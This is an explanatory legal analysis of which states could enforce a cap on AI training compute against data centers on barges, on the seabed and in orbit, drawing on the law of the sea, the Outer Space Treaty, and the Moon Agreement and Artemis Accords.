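A state must claim a 200-nautical-mile exclusive economic zone (EEZ) to have rights over its waters, and more than 140 states have done so, according to Proelss's *Exclusive Economic Zone*, a legal commentary on the convention. If a state has not claimed an EEZ, the waters beyond its territorial sea are high seas.

Article 56 gives the coastal state rights over the zone's resources and over other ways of exploiting it economically, such as producing energy from water and wind. Article 60 adds the exclusive right to build or authorize certain structures and to regulate their operation and use. This right covers all artificial islands, any installation that might interfere with the coastal state's rights, and installations for the purposes in Article 56 "and other economic purposes".

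The more convincing reading of those last words is that they cover economic purposes in the ordinary sense, including selling computing from a moored platform. Article 56 already covers economic exploitation of the zone, so the extra words would add little if they covered only that. A narrower reading limits them to purposes similar to the ones in Article 56, which would exclude a data center because selling computing has nothing to do with the zone's fish, oil or wind. If the platform runs on wave or wind power, the coastal state also has rights over its energy supply.

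The coastal state's case would be weaker against a foreign government that used a cluster only for military research. The coastal state could still argue that the cluster interfered with its rights in the zone. If the convention gives neither side authority over the cluster, under Article 59 the two should resolve the conflict fairly in light of all the circumstances. That standard is slow to apply, and its results are hard to predict.

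The coastal state could also call the cluster an artificial island, since Article 60 covers artificial islands whatever their purpose. *Floating sovereign tech island paradises* (2023), a post on an international law blog, starts from this classification in discussing the barges that Del Complex advertised as satire. But the convention does not define "artificial island", and the term fits reclaimed land better than a floating hull. Under Article 60, an artificial island has no territorial sea of its own, so its owner could not use it to claim the surrounding water.

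### When is a barge a ship?

Article 60 does not apply to ships. Under Article 58, foreign ships in an EEZ keep the freedom of navigation and related uses of the sea, and their flag state normally has exclusive jurisdiction over them. The convention does not define "ship".

Mobile drilling rigs raise the same problem. States commonly treat a rig as a ship while it moves between sites and as an installation while it drills. By that test, a barge that stays moored for months with power and data cables attached is an installation, even if it has a hull, flies a flag and is called a ship in its owner's paperwork. Offshore magazine reports that the Singaporean shipbuilder Seatrium has obtained approval in principle for a 30-megawatt floating data center from Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships. The approval concerns engineering and does not settle which state may regulate the data center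 once it is built.

Panthalassa's Ocean 3 is harder to classify. It uses waves to propel itself and to lift seawater into a reservoir, which then drives a turbine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*. It looks like a ship because it propels itself. But it also produces energy from the water, so in a foreign EEZ the coastal state could require a permit for energy production without deciding what kind of craft it is.

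The coastal state has the weakest claim over a conventional ship that carries its own fuel and trains models as it sails. In the *Virginia G* case of 2014, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a coastal state could regulate fuel sales to foreign fishing boats in its exclusive economic zone, because of its rights over fish, but had no general power over other fuel sales between ships there. Commercial activity aboard a ship therefore does not by itself give the coastal state authority, and a computing ship that kept moving would probably be subject only to its flag state.

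A Finnish case shows how strictly courts may apply the flag rule. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed charges against officers of a Cook Islands-flagged tanker over damage to undersea cables. Lloyd's List reports that the court found it had no jurisdiction, although the events took place in Finland's EEZ. Prosecutors appealed, but two shipping lawyers told Lloyd's List that the convention allowed no other result.

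### The *Arctic Sunrise* and the limits of enforcement

In September 2013 Greenpeace used the Dutch-flagged ship *Arctic Sunrise* to protest at Prirazlomnaya, a Russian oil platform in the country's exclusive economic zone in the Barents Sea. Two campaigners climbed the side of the platform. The next day Russian forces boarded the ship from a helicopter, and the coast guard later towed it to Murmansk. Russia charged the 30 people aboard with piracy, then changed the charge to hooliganism.

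The Netherlands brought a case under the convention and won. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Arbitral Tribunal Renders Award on the Merits* (2015) explains why the tribunal rejected each possible justification for the boarding. Piracy did not justify it because the convention defines piracy as an act against another ship, and a platform is not a ship. Article 60 allows a safety zone of up to 500 meters around a platform, and Russia could have chased the *Arctic Sunrise* for a violation there. But such a chase, known as hot pursuit, must be uninterrupted, and Russia's was not.

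The tribunal also found no evidence that the ship had broken Russian laws on oil and gas, and no reasonable basis for suspecting terrorism. It accepted that a coastal state may act on either ground when the facts support it. In 2017 the tribunal awarded the Netherlands just under €5.4 million (Kill, 2018, *Arctic Sunrise Arbitration (Netherlands/Russia) (Award on Compensation) (Perm. Ct. Arb.)*).

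A coastal state that closed a moored data center would have a stronger legal case than Russia had, because Article 60 gives it exclusive jurisdiction over the installation. Acting against nearby ships, such as a supply vessel bringing chips or a tug towing the barge away, would be legally harder. Article 111 allows hot pursuit of a ship that has broken the coastal state's valid EEZ laws. The pursuit must begin inside the zone, after a signal to stop, and must end if the ship reaches the territorial sea of its own state or a third state.

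The coastal state also risks a compensation claim from the flag state if it decides that a barge is an installation and a tribunal later disagrees. In the *Arctic Sunrise* case, the tribunal let the Netherlands claim on behalf of the ship's owner and everyone aboard, although they came from 19 countries.

### The seabed has different borders from the water

A coastal state's continental shelf includes the seabed out to at least 200 nautical miles, and farther where the submerged edge of the continent extends beyond that. Article 76 usually limits the shelf to 350 nautical miles from the coast or 100 nautical miles beyond the line where the water is 2,500 meters deep. A state has rights over its shelf without having to claim them.

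Article 80 applies the rules of Article 60, with any necessary changes, to installations on the continental shelf. A server module on the seabed 300 nautical miles out might therefore need the coastal state's permission, although a ship directly above it would be on the high seas. Article 80 carries over all of Article 60, including "other economic purposes", so the coastal state has a better argument than an owner who objects that shelf rights concern natural resources and that the servers use none. Article 81 also gives the coastal state control over drilling on the shelf "for all purposes", and an operator might need to drill to anchor a large module.

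The convention calls the deep seabed beyond the continental shelf "the Area." Part XI declares the Area the common heritage of mankind and puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of "activities" there. Article 1 defines those activities as exploring for and exploiting resources, and Article 133 limits resources to minerals. The Authority could therefore regulate computers on a mining platform, but it has no power to license, inspect or close a module that merely sits on the seabed and trains models.

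A few provisions of Part XI go beyond mining. Article 137 forbids anyone to appropriate part of the Area, Article 141 reserves it for peaceful purposes, and Article 147 requires other users of the sea to show reasonable regard for mining. A civilian data center could comply with all three. The Seabed Treaty would not restrict it either, because that treaty covers only weapons.

### Flag states and platforms on the high seas

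Under Article 92, only a ship's flag state has jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions. That state could require a license for AI chips on board, send an inspector or order the owner to switch the machines off.

Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires the flag state to exercise effective control over "administrative, technical and social matters" on its ships. The specific duties concern safety, such as surveys, qualified crews and the prevention of collisions. The article does not require the flag state to limit computing. Another state with clear grounds to believe that the flag state is neglecting its duties can report the facts to it. The flag state must then investigate, but it decides for itself whether any action is appropriate.

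Owners can choose a flag state with lax oversight. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag, but the Law of the Sea tribunal ruled in 1999 that other states cannot refuse to recognize a ship's nationality because the link is weak. A government could also operate the ship itself. If it uses the ship only for non-commercial service, Article 96 makes the ship completely immune from every other state's jurisdiction on the high seas.

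The law is less clear for a fixed platform. Article 87 includes the freedom to build artificial islands and installations "permitted under international law", but no article makes a platform subject to one state as Article 92 does for ships. Article 109, on unauthorized broadcasting, mentions an installation's "State of registry", so the drafters evidently expected that states might register platforms, though they did not require it.

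Jurisdiction most likely belongs to the state that built or authorized the platform, and the owner's home state can probably regulate it too. If neither had joined an agreement to cap compute, other states would have no clear right to board the platform. This gap matters less in practice because engineers build fixed platforms in a few hundred meters of water, while the deep ocean is several kilometers deep. Most water that shallow is over some state's continental shelf, where Article 80 applies.

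### Environmental assessment on the high seas

The high-seas biodiversity agreement, adopted in 2023 and in force since January 2026, adds a duty to examine such projects in waters and on seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A party must screen any planned activity under its jurisdiction or control if the effects on the marine environment may be more than minor or transitory, or are poorly understood. It must do a full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant harm.

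A data center turns nearly all of its electricity into heat. A 50-megawatt cluster would warm about 2.4 cubic meters of seawater by 5 degrees Celsius every second. The law of the sea convention counts harmful releases of energy as pollution, which could include waste heat. Because there is little experience with large clusters on the open ocean, a party would probably have to screen the first ones. It is less certain that the party would then need to do a full assessment, because currents would disperse the heat.

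Even a full assessment would do little to enforce a compute cap. It would cover harm to sea life, not what the chips were training, and the party responsible for the project would make the final decision. Its main value would be publicity, since the agreement requires parties to publish information from their screenings and assessments, and other governments might learn from it that a cluster was planned. A flag state outside the agreement would not have this duty. The older law of the sea convention also requires assessments, in Article 206, but only "as far as practicable".

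### The same cluster at 10, 100 and 300 nautical miles

Suppose a Singaporean company owns a 50-megawatt floating cluster and registers it in Liberia. Suppose also that Singapore and the nearest coastal state have joined an agreement to cap compute, but Liberia has not.

| Distance from the coast | Cluster stays moored | Cluster keeps moving as a ship |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles | The coastal state may license, inspect and close it (Article 2) | The coastal state may stop it if its passage is not innocent (Articles 19 and 25) |
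| 100 nautical miles | The coastal state may do the same if it has claimed an EEZ (Article 60) | Liberia has jurisdiction (Articles 58 and 92) |
| 300 nautical miles | Liberia has jurisdiction if the cluster still counts as a ship, but the coastal state may object if the cluster is fixed to its shelf (Articles 80 and 92) | Liberia has jurisdiction (Article 92) |

If the cluster were moored 10 nautical miles offshore, the coastal state could close it and seize the chips under its own law. It could do the same at 100 nautical miles, unless the owner persuaded a court that the cluster was a ship. If the crew cast off before the inspectors came, the coastal state would have to start a lawful pursuit while the cluster was still in the zone.

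If the cluster was 300 nautical miles out and not fixed to the continental shelf, the coastal state could do little beyond complaining to Liberia. It would have some leverage if the cluster sent its results ashore by cable, because Article 79 lets a state set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea. Sending the results by satellite would avoid those conditions. Liberia would have the authority to stop the training, but no treaty would require it to do so.

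At any of the three distances, however, Singapore could order the company to stop. It could not board the cluster at 300 nautical miles without Liberia's consent, but it might not need to. A company that runs 39,000 chips from an office in Singapore can shut them down from there, and a court can fine the company or seize its local assets if it refuses.

### Rules that follow the owner

International law allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, and the law of the sea convention sometimes requires it to. Under Article 117, states must regulate their nationals' fishing on the high seas. Article 139 makes a state responsible for the conduct of its nationals, and of companies that it or its nationals effectively control, when they mine in the Area.

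The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also offers a precedent from arms control, because it requires each party to extend its criminal law to banned activities by its citizens anywhere in the world. A compute cap could use the same approach but would have to explicitly include companies, since the convention's provision covers only individuals.

The United States has gone further in its own law, although it never joined the law of the sea convention. Its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 bars Americans from mining the deep seabed without authorization. The law covers individuals, companies organized in the United States and foreign companies under American control. It disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed. Congress could write a similar law for AI training without waiting for a treaty. The Commerce Department already applies some chip rules to people rather than places.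 Since October 2022, Americans have needed a license to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.

The United States accepts most of the convention's rules as customary law, with Part XI as the main exception. President Ronald Reagan claimed an American EEZ in March 1983, including jurisdiction over installations "having economic purposes". A foreign company therefore could not moor a cluster 100 nautical miles off California and escape US jurisdiction on the grounds that the United States has not joined the convention. However, domestic law may not cover such a cluster. The main statute for the outer continental shelf applies federal law to artificial islands and to seabed installations that produce resources or energy, and a floating data center might be neither. Congress might have to pass a new law before an agency could order the cluster to shut down.

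A developer could avoid a nationality rule by setting up a company in a state outside the cap, selling it the cluster and renting back the computing. The law would therefore have to cover foreign companies under domestic control and customers who commission the training, as well as registered owners. If the developer, the owner and the engineers all came from states outside the cap, only the flag state could regulate the ship on the high seas.

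## Which state answers for a data center in orbit?

On the high seas, a flag state must exercise effective control over its ships. The Outer Space Treaty gives states a broader responsibility. A state must answer for its companies' satellites as well as its own, and must supervise them for as long as they operate. The treaty does not limit computing, but a state that joined a compute cap could use this authority to apply the cap in orbit.

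The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Treaty* lists 118 parties, including all the major space powers. Iran, which launches its own satellites, has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

### Responsibility, liability and jurisdiction

Articles VI, VII and VIII of the Outer Space Treaty each link a satellite to a state, but not always to the same one. The United Nations (2002) publishes these articles and the later conventions that add detail to them.

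Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each party responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a company carries them out. A company needs "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". This goes beyond ordinary international law, under which a state usually answers only for conduct attributable to it (Liameti, 2022, *Acquisition of rights and dispute settlement with regard to international transactions*).

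The treaty does not define "national activities" or "appropriate". Liameti counts both what a state's nationals do and what anyone does from its territory as national activities. *Towards ‘Flags of Convenience’ in Space?* (von der Dunk, 2012) compares a dozen or so national space laws, some of which apply by territory, some by nationality and some by a mixture. Two states can therefore both have a duty to supervise the same satellite, or each can assume that the other is doing it.

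Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes the launching state liable for damage that a satellite causes to other countries or their citizens. A state qualifies if it launches the satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so one satellite can have several launching states. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft even without fault, but for damage in orbit only if it was at fault. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed.

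In the convention, "damage" means death, injury, harm to health or loss of property. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) points out that these rules suit physical accidents, not the losses a data center is more likely to cause, such as a leak of customers' data. A forbidden training run would not damage anything by itself. If someone later used the resulting model in an attack, the victim would struggle to show that the satellite had caused the harm.

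Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space. This state of registry can apply its laws to the satellite, much as a flag state can apply its laws to a ship, and could order the operator to stop a training run. If an American company launches a satellite from Florida and the United States registers it, the United States answers for it under all three articles.

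### What the register reveals

The Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975, lets only a launching state register a satellite. If a satellite has several launching states, they must agree on which one will register it. They may also make a separate agreement about jurisdiction and control.

The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs asked officials from 46 countries and the European Space Agency how they decide which satellites to register. Its *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023) reports that many countries register a satellite if one of their own companies owns or steers it. One country used to ask who steered the satellite, and now asks which authority governs the company that steers it. Countries that only provide the launch site generally want the customer's country to register the satellite. A few have reluctantly registered a foreign satellite so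 that it would not be left off every registry.

The state of registry must send the UN the names of the launching states, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the satellite's "general function". The last entry can be as short as "Commercial communications satellite", which is what the UN published for NSS-5, a satellite that belonged to the Dutch company New Skies Satellites. A government could describe an orbital data center as a "commercial computing satellite" and comply fully, without mentioning the number of chips or whether they trained models.

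The deadline for giving the UN information about a satellite is "as soon as practicable", which UNOOSA found can mean anything from days to years. One satellite of SpaceX's planned type might finish a run at the proposed limit in about a month, possibly before the UN had received any information about it. Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty also asks states to report the nature, conduct and results of their space activities, but only as far as "feasible and practicable".

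A compute cap could require more detailed registry entries without amending the Registration Convention, because Article IV already lets a state of registry add information. The parties could agree to list the type and number of chips on each satellite. Inspectors could then compare that list with their count from before launch.

### From the treaty to the company

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction and control over the space objects it registers. If the United States joined an agreement requiring each party to prevent training runs above 10^24 FLOP anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, the limit would therefore cover satellites on the American registry. Congress would probably have to pass a law to make the limit binding on companies. The government could then use the supervision that Article VI already requires to demand records of what the chips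 had computed, and could punish an operator that exceeded the limit.

Lawyers might disagree about whether a company's secret violation would put the United States itself in breach. On a broad reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a company's activities in space count as the state's own, so a forbidden training run would break the cap even if officials had supervised carefully. Article III supports this reading, since it requires states to follow international law in space. A narrower reading relies on Article VI's requirement that states ensure their companies conform to "the present Treaty". That treaty does not limit training, so on this reading Article VI would add nothing to the duties in the cap. The drafters of a cap could avoid the dispute by stating that each party answers for its companies' runs.

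Governments also have considerable practical influence over their satellite companies. During the conflict between the United States and Iran, pressure from Washington led commercial operators to stop selling images of the region, according to The Space Review's *Space race or space divide*. Of the 16,819 active satellites, 11,041 belong to SpaceX's Starlink network, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Active satellite population “rises 29% in last year to nearly 17,000”*. If SpaceX also came to dominate orbital computing, American membership would bring most of that computing under the cap.

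### Choosing a registry

A company could try to avoid the cap by registering its satellites in a country outside it, as shipowners do with flags of convenience. *Flags of Convenience and the Commercial Space Flight Industry* (Taghdiri, 2015) argues that current international law is inadequate to deal with this practice. Space law does not even require the "genuine link" that the law of the sea requires between a ship and its flag state. The Space Review has described a similar problem with patents, which a company might evade by registering its spacecraft in a country where the inventor has no protection.

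Registry shopping is harder in space than at sea, though, because the company needs a country that qualifies as a launching state. The easiest way for a country to qualify is through procurement, since governments have not agreed on what counts as procuring a launch. A subsidiary in the chosen country could buy the launch, and that country's government could then accept the role of launching state.

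Von der Dunk thinks liability should make governments cautious about which satellites they register. The Liability Convention sets no upper limit on compensation, so a careless government could face an enormous bill. This is a reasonable argument about safety, but it does not help enforce a compute cap. A government pays for a crash whether the satellite was training models or relaying phone calls, so allowing training runs above the cap would hardly increase its liability. It could insist on high safety standards and still attract developers by staying outside the cap.

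Members of the cap would have some leverage. Only about a dozen countries can put satellites into orbit. If one of them joined the cap and provided the launch, it would be a launching state, with a say in who registered the satellite. It could insist on registering the satellite itself, or on an agreement that gave it jurisdiction over the computers on board. In 2012, von der Dunk proposed adding a genuine-link rule to space law, and argued that governments could more easily agree on it before any country had an interest in cheap registration.

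### Unregistered and resold satellites

Some spacecraft are unregistered. In July 2024 UNOOSA said states had registered about 88 percent of satellites and other spacecraft ever launched. By February 2026 the figure on UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* had fallen to 85 percent. Some of the decline may be because registration has lagged behind a rapid increase in launches. Article VIII gives no state jurisdiction over an unregistered satellite, but the operator's home state must still supervise it under Article VI. An operator whose government had joined the cap would therefore gain little by leaving its satellites unregistered.

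Satellites sold in orbit are harder to assign to a state, because the buyer's country may have had no part in the launch. New Skies took over two satellites, NSS-6 and NSS-7, after other companies had launched them in 2002. In the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003* (2003), the Dutch government said it was neither their launching state nor their state of registry, but it accepted responsibility for their operation under Article VI and claimed jurisdiction and control under Article VIII. On this view, a cap that applied to everything under a party's "jurisdiction or control" would have covered both satellites.

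Other governments might not accept as much. Some told UNOOSA that they could not register a satellite they had not launched, even if one of their companies bought it. Another learned of a sale only after it happened. Hermida (2003), in *Transfer of satellites in orbit*, argues that existing law leaves room for transfers to non-launching states, but national practice is still inconsistent. The UN General Assembly's nonbinding *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008) suggests that the state of registry report the date of the change, the new owner or operator and any new function.

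A cap would be most at risk if a company in a member state sold an orbiting data center to a company in a non-member state. The seller's country would remain the state of registry, but the people controlling the computers would live under another government. One country told UNOOSA that a seller must first get its permission and provide a letter in which the buyer promises to have the satellite registered in the buyer's own country. Members of a cap could go further and refuse permission for sales to buyers in non-member states.

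### Runs that cross several jurisdictions

A developer could also divide a run among satellites registered in different states, with data moving between them. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) notes that data may originate in one jurisdiction, cross links registered in others and end up in yet another. LaRivee and Petit (2026), in *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, imagine a company with Gulf investors that routes data across an American and a Chinese constellation.

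If four states each supervised a quarter of a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, each would see only 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the proposed limit but high enough to need approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The states would have to share their figures and add them up.

When a customer rents time on foreign satellites, it is also unclear whether the customer's country is responsible, because Article VI covers activities "in outer space" and the customer is on the ground. Liameti holds that space law also covers operations conducted from the Earth's surface. If so, the customer's country might be responsible too. Either way, that country can regulate its own nationals without relying on the Outer Space Treaty, as it can at sea. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) observes that this power gives governments some control over data centers abroad through the companies that operate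 them, and governments can use it on customers too.

Suppose a Canadian developer rents four satellites from a company in the United Arab Emirates. SpaceX launched them from Florida, and the United States agreed that the Emirates would register them. Canada and the United States have joined the cap, but the Emirates has not. If the satellites match SpaceX's planned design and have fast enough links, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

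| State | Connection to the run | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | State of registry and home of the operator | Order the operator to stop, though no treaty requires it to |
| United States | Launching state | Claim no authority over the computers unless it kept some by agreement, though it is liable if a satellite causes damage |
| Canada | Home of the developer | Order the developer to stop and punish it, as the cap requires |

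Canada could not switch off the satellites, but it could make the developer cancel the run by threatening fines or prosecution. The Emirates would have broken no obligation by letting the run continue. If the developer moved to Dubai and cut its ties with Canada, Canada would lose its authority too. In that case, only the United States could have prevented the run, by refusing before the launch to let a state outside the cap register the satellites.

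### Is orbit a legal vacuum?

Some writers think the law barely applies to orbital data centers. In JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), Vishal Sharma, an advocate for AI governance, warns of "Legal Ghost Ships", processors beyond the reach of any democratic audit or subpoena. Jones Walker, an American law firm, notes that privacy laws depend on where data is processed, which is hard to determine on a satellite that crosses many countries a day. LaRivee and Petit accept that governments are responsible for satellites, but say no legal framework settles who owns the data on them.

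Lupi and de Sá e Frade, who practice law in Lisbon, write that data centers in orbit are "not in a regulatory vacuum". The rules of the state of registry apply first. Other countries' privacy, cybersecurity and AI laws may also apply, so an operator could face competing claims of authority.

The treaties support Lupi and de Sá e Frade on who is responsible. Article VI assigns the supervision of a satellite to the "appropriate" state, although Sharma writes that it names the launching state. The Dutch government accepted that role for two satellites that it said it had not launched.

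The law ties activity in orbit to states more firmly than activity on the high seas. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, whereas a flag state is not automatically responsible for what a private shipowner does. Only a launching state can register a satellite, but any country can register ships, even if it is landlocked. Physical enforcement is easier at sea, because a navy can board a ship with the flag state's consent or the police can wait for it to reach port, while Sharma is right that no court can send officers to seize a server in orbit.

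The disputes about privacy also matter less for a compute cap. A privacy regulator has to work out whose law protects each customer's data, but any government with authority over the operator or the developer could stop a training run, and at least one nearly always has that authority. However, that government has no limit to enforce unless it has joined a cap or passed its own law.

In *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the space company Aetherflux, proposes simplifying the law by treating an American-licensed satellite as American soil for privacy and export rules. Only the law of the satellite's flag state would apply to data while it was in orbit. The rule would confirm that a state of registry can regulate the computing on board, and it would also benefit companies like Aetherflux. But if governments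 extended it to training, Canada might lose its authority over the job on the Emirati satellites.

### What other states could do about a breach

A government that suspected a forbidden training run could try Article IX, which lets a party request consultations about another party's planned activity if it has reason to expect "potentially harmful interference" with the peaceful use of space. Training a model on a satellite interferes with nearby satellites no more than using a model there to answer questions. A very large constellation might qualify because of crowding, but the consultations would then be about collisions, not the training run. Article IX also does not give the requesting state a veto.

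If the state responsible for the satellite had joined the cap, another party could accuse it of breaking its obligations and demand that it stop the run. China made a similar complaint about private satellites in December 2021, when it told the UN that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites and pointed out that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies. The United States replied that the risk of collision had been too low to require an emergency warning. The treaty has no court or compulsory procedure that could have decided who was right.

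A state that breaks an obligation must also make amends, where possible by restoring the earlier situation. For a forbidden training run, that would mean deleting the model, though the other parties would have trouble confirming that no copies survived.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. An injured state may take countermeasures to make the violator comply, which are acts that would normally break the injured state's own obligations to the violator. The injured state must first demand compliance and usually offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and must not involve force. Suspending a trade concession could meet these conditions. Shooting down the satellite would not, and the debris could hit satellites of countries outside the dispute.

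All the other parties to a cap could probably claim to be injured by a breach. The commission's commentary treats disarmament treaties as a special case, because each state's compliance depends on everyone else's. It gives the example of a state that makes a new territorial claim in Antarctica in breach of the Antarctic Treaty, which would injure all the other parties. Members of a cap could also respond to a serious breach by suspending the cap, but this would permit the runs they had wanted to prevent.

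Other governments could not take countermeasures against a state outside the cap, such as the Emirates in the example, because it would have broken no obligation. They could take only steps that are lawful anyway, such as refusing to buy computing from its satellites. In the versions of the proposed EU Space Act that Lupi and de Sá e Frade analyzed, a company that does the first processing of data from space could supply that data in the EU only if it came from satellites on the Union's own registry. Members of a cap could similarly close their markets to computing from satellites that no member had registered. That would hurt a company that sold computing, but not a developer that only wanted to train a model for itself.

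## What do the Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords show about binding spacefaring states?

A compute cap would cover the satellites on a country's registry only if that country had joined the agreement setting the cap. Two agreements about the Moon give some idea of how readily spacefaring states accept new limits. No country that has landed a spacecraft safely on the Moon belongs to the binding Moon Agreement of 1979, while 78 countries have signed the non-binding Artemis Accords of 2020.

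### What the Moon Agreement added

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space drafted the Moon Agreement during the 1970s. The committee works by consensus, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union blocked the text. The agreement covers the Moon, orbits around it, and the other celestial bodies of the solar system. It does not cover orbits around the Earth, so it would not apply to the data centers SpaceX plans to put there.

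Article 3 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) bans any threat or use of force on the Moon. It also forbids using the Moon to threaten or attack the Earth or a spacecraft. The Outer Space Treaty had already banned military bases and weapons tests on the lunar surface. Article 1 of the Moon Agreement counts orbits around the Moon as part of the Moon, so the agreement appears to extend those rules to lunar orbit, where the earlier treaty allows conventional weapons.

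Article 15 of the Moon Agreement lets any party visit the others' vehicles, equipment and stations on the Moon after giving reasonable notice. The Outer Space Treaty allows similar visits only on a reciprocal basis, a condition the Moon Agreement drops. A party that suspects a breach can also demand consultations. The accused state must begin them without delay, and any other party may join. If the talks fail, either side can ask the UN secretary-general for help without the other's consent, but the secretary-general cannot order an inspection.

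The reporting duties are fairly demanding. A party must tell the UN the purpose of each lunar mission, and if the mission lasts more than 60 days, it must report on progress every 30 days for the first six months. It must also report each year whether the purpose of any lunar station has changed. If a party built a data center on the Moon, the other parties would know about it and could visit it, but they would have no stated right to see records of what the chips had computed.

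Article 11 of the Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". This means that no state or company may own the resources while they are in the ground, and all countries share in the benefits of using them. The law of the sea convention applies the same principle to deep-seabed minerals. The parties promise to set up an international regime for mining when it "is about to become feasible". The regime must share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for the countries that contributed to exploration. Article 11 does not specify who would run the regime or how large anyone's share would be, so a state that joined in 1979 could not estimate what it would have to give up.

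### Seventeen parties and one withdrawal

The L5 Society, an American group that wanted to build settlements in space, led a campaign against ratifying the Moon Agreement, and the Senate held hearings in July 1980, according to the encyclopedia entry *Moon Treaty*. The group objected that the common-heritage principle would discourage private investment and leave settlers without secure rights to the materials around them. The United States never signed, and the Soviet Union also stayed out, although it had no private mining companies to protect. Soviet delegates had resisted the common-heritage language for much of the drafting.

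The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications to take effect, and it did not get the fifth until June 1984. The United Nations' depositary list for the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* shows 17 parties, including Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands and Pakistan. Kazakhstan, where Russia uses the Baikonur launch site, is also a party. France and India signed in the early 1980s but have not ratified.

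Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in 2012. On 5 January 2023, less than six months after signing the Artemis Accords, it gave notice that it would leave a year later. No state had previously withdrawn from any of the five UN space treaties, according to McGill's *The Moon Agreement*. Finnigan (2023), writing for the nonprofit For All Moonkind, which works to protect historic sites in space, welcomes the departure and suggests that the limits on mining in Article 11 may have been the reason.

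Saudi Arabia may have withdrawn from the Moon Agreement because it signed the Artemis Accords, but *Space Law of Saudi Arabia* (2023) notes that the kingdom had not revealed its official reasons. It had announced a goal of becoming one of the top five spacefaring states. Signing the Accords cannot be the whole explanation, because 12 of the Moon Agreement's 17 remaining parties, including Australia, the Netherlands and Türkiye, have signed them too and evidently do not think they have to choose between the two.

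### Was it the mining rules or the arms control?

The evidence suggests that Article 11 was the obstacle, at least for the United States. The American campaign against the agreement was about property and resources, and Washington rejected the common-heritage regime for seabed minerals soon afterward. In April 2020 President Donald Trump issued an executive order on space resources, declaring that the United States does not view outer space as a global commons and directing the State Department to object if anyone treated the Moon Agreement as customary law.

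The history of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea supports this explanation. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom joined only after a 1994 agreement changed the convention's seabed mining rules to suit industrialized countries. Some space lawyers have proposed a similar supplement to the Moon Agreement.

The arms control clauses met much less opposition. The UN list records only one declaration about the Moon Agreement. In it, France says that the ban on force in Article 3 merely restates the UN Charter. This is weak evidence by itself, since a government that dislikes a treaty can stay out without explaining why. But the main space powers had already accepted most of Article 3 in the Outer Space Treaty, and none of them had weapons on the Moon to give up.

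Indifference is a better explanation than opposition to Article 11 for why most other governments did not join. Most developing countries stayed out too, although they were supposed to benefit from the sharing. They had no lunar missions, and nobody was about to mine the Moon, so ratifying would have brought them little for decades.

A compute cap resembles Article 11 of the Moon Agreement more than Article 3, because it would restrict a business in which companies have already invested. The draft by Scher and colleagues also lets the parties change the thresholds later, so a government that joined would again be accepting a cost it could not estimate.

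### What the Artemis Accords ask of a signatory

Artemis is the American program to return people to the Moon. NASA, the US space agency, and the State Department drafted the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for countries that want to take part, and eight countries signed them in October 2020. Countries can also sign without joining the program. Vietnam became the 78th signatory on 28 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). India, Japan, France and most other countries that can reach orbit have signed, but China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have not.

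The Accords are a political commitment, so a signatory that ignores them breaks no law unless it also breaks a treaty. Their ten principles include transparency, emergency assistance and registration of spacecraft. SpacePolicyOnline's *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026) explains that they cover only governments' civil activities, not companies or national security. They therefore contain no arms control beyond a promise to cooperate peacefully.

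The Accords' position on mining is nearly the opposite of Article 11 of the Moon Agreement. The signatories affirm that extracting resources does not inherently amount to claiming territory, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. The US Congress had acted on the same view in 2015, when it gave Americans legal rights to resources they obtain in space.

The Accords also provide for safety zones. A government working on the Moon can announce an area where someone else's activity might cause harmful interference, such as dust from a landing, and other signatories should coordinate with it before going there. The size of the zone should fit the operation, and everyone keeps the right of access. But a zone around a valuable ice deposit could work much like a claim if other countries stayed away to avoid a dispute.

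No body checks whether signatories keep these promises. Their representatives meet instead, most recently at the fourth annual workshop in Lima in May 2026 (NASA, 2026).

| | Moon Agreement (1979) | Artemis Accords (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding treaty | Political commitment |
| Members | 17 parties | 78 signatories |
| Main space powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India | Russia, China |
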